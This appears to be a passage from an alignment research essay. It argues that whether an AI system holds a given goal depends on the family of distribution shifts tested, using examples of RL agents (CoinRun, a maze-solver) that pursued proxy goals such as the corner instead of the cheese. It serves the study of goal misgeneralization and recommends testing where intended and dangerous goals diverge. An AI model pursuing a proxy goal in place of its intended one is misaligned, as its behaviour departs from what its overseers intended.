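Whether a goal passes depends on choices such as the family of shifts, much as solubility depends on the choice of liquid. Gold does not dissolve in water but does dissolve in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid, so "gold is soluble" is incomplete until someone names the liquid. Chemists choose the liquid according to their interests, but those interests do not affect whether gold dissolves in it. Similarly, once someone states the family of shifts, the class of goals, the tolerance and the boundary of the system, whether a given goal passes is a fact about the system. If two observers then disagree, they disagree about how the system would behave, and at least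 one of them is wrong. Several goals may pass at once, but which ones pass is also a fact about the system.

Defining the true goal as the candidate pursued consistently across the widest family of shifts works for the CoinRun families in the table, because each contains the one before it. It fails when neither family contains the other. The maze-solving network, for example, pursued the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others, and neither set of layouts includes the other. Counting situations doesn't show which set is wider, because any situation can be divided into a thousand by varying the colour of the walls.

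Reporting which goals survive which families of shifts is more informative than choosing one family, and the report does not depend on which family anyone prefers. For the CoinRun agent, it would show that "get the coin" survives every tested change that leaves the coin at the end and fails when the coin moves. A goal can survive some families and fail others, which is why Shah and colleagues, whose definition makes goals depend on the environment, say that a system has no unique "revealed objective", the goal that best describes its behaviour. In practice the report is never complete, so researchers have to decide which shifts to test first. For someone worried about harm, the most useful shifts are those where the intended goal and a dangerous alternative would lead to different behaviour, however unlikely those shifts are. It is also useful to test separately whether the system can still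 see and act. Choosing tests this way does not determine their results, which depend on the system.
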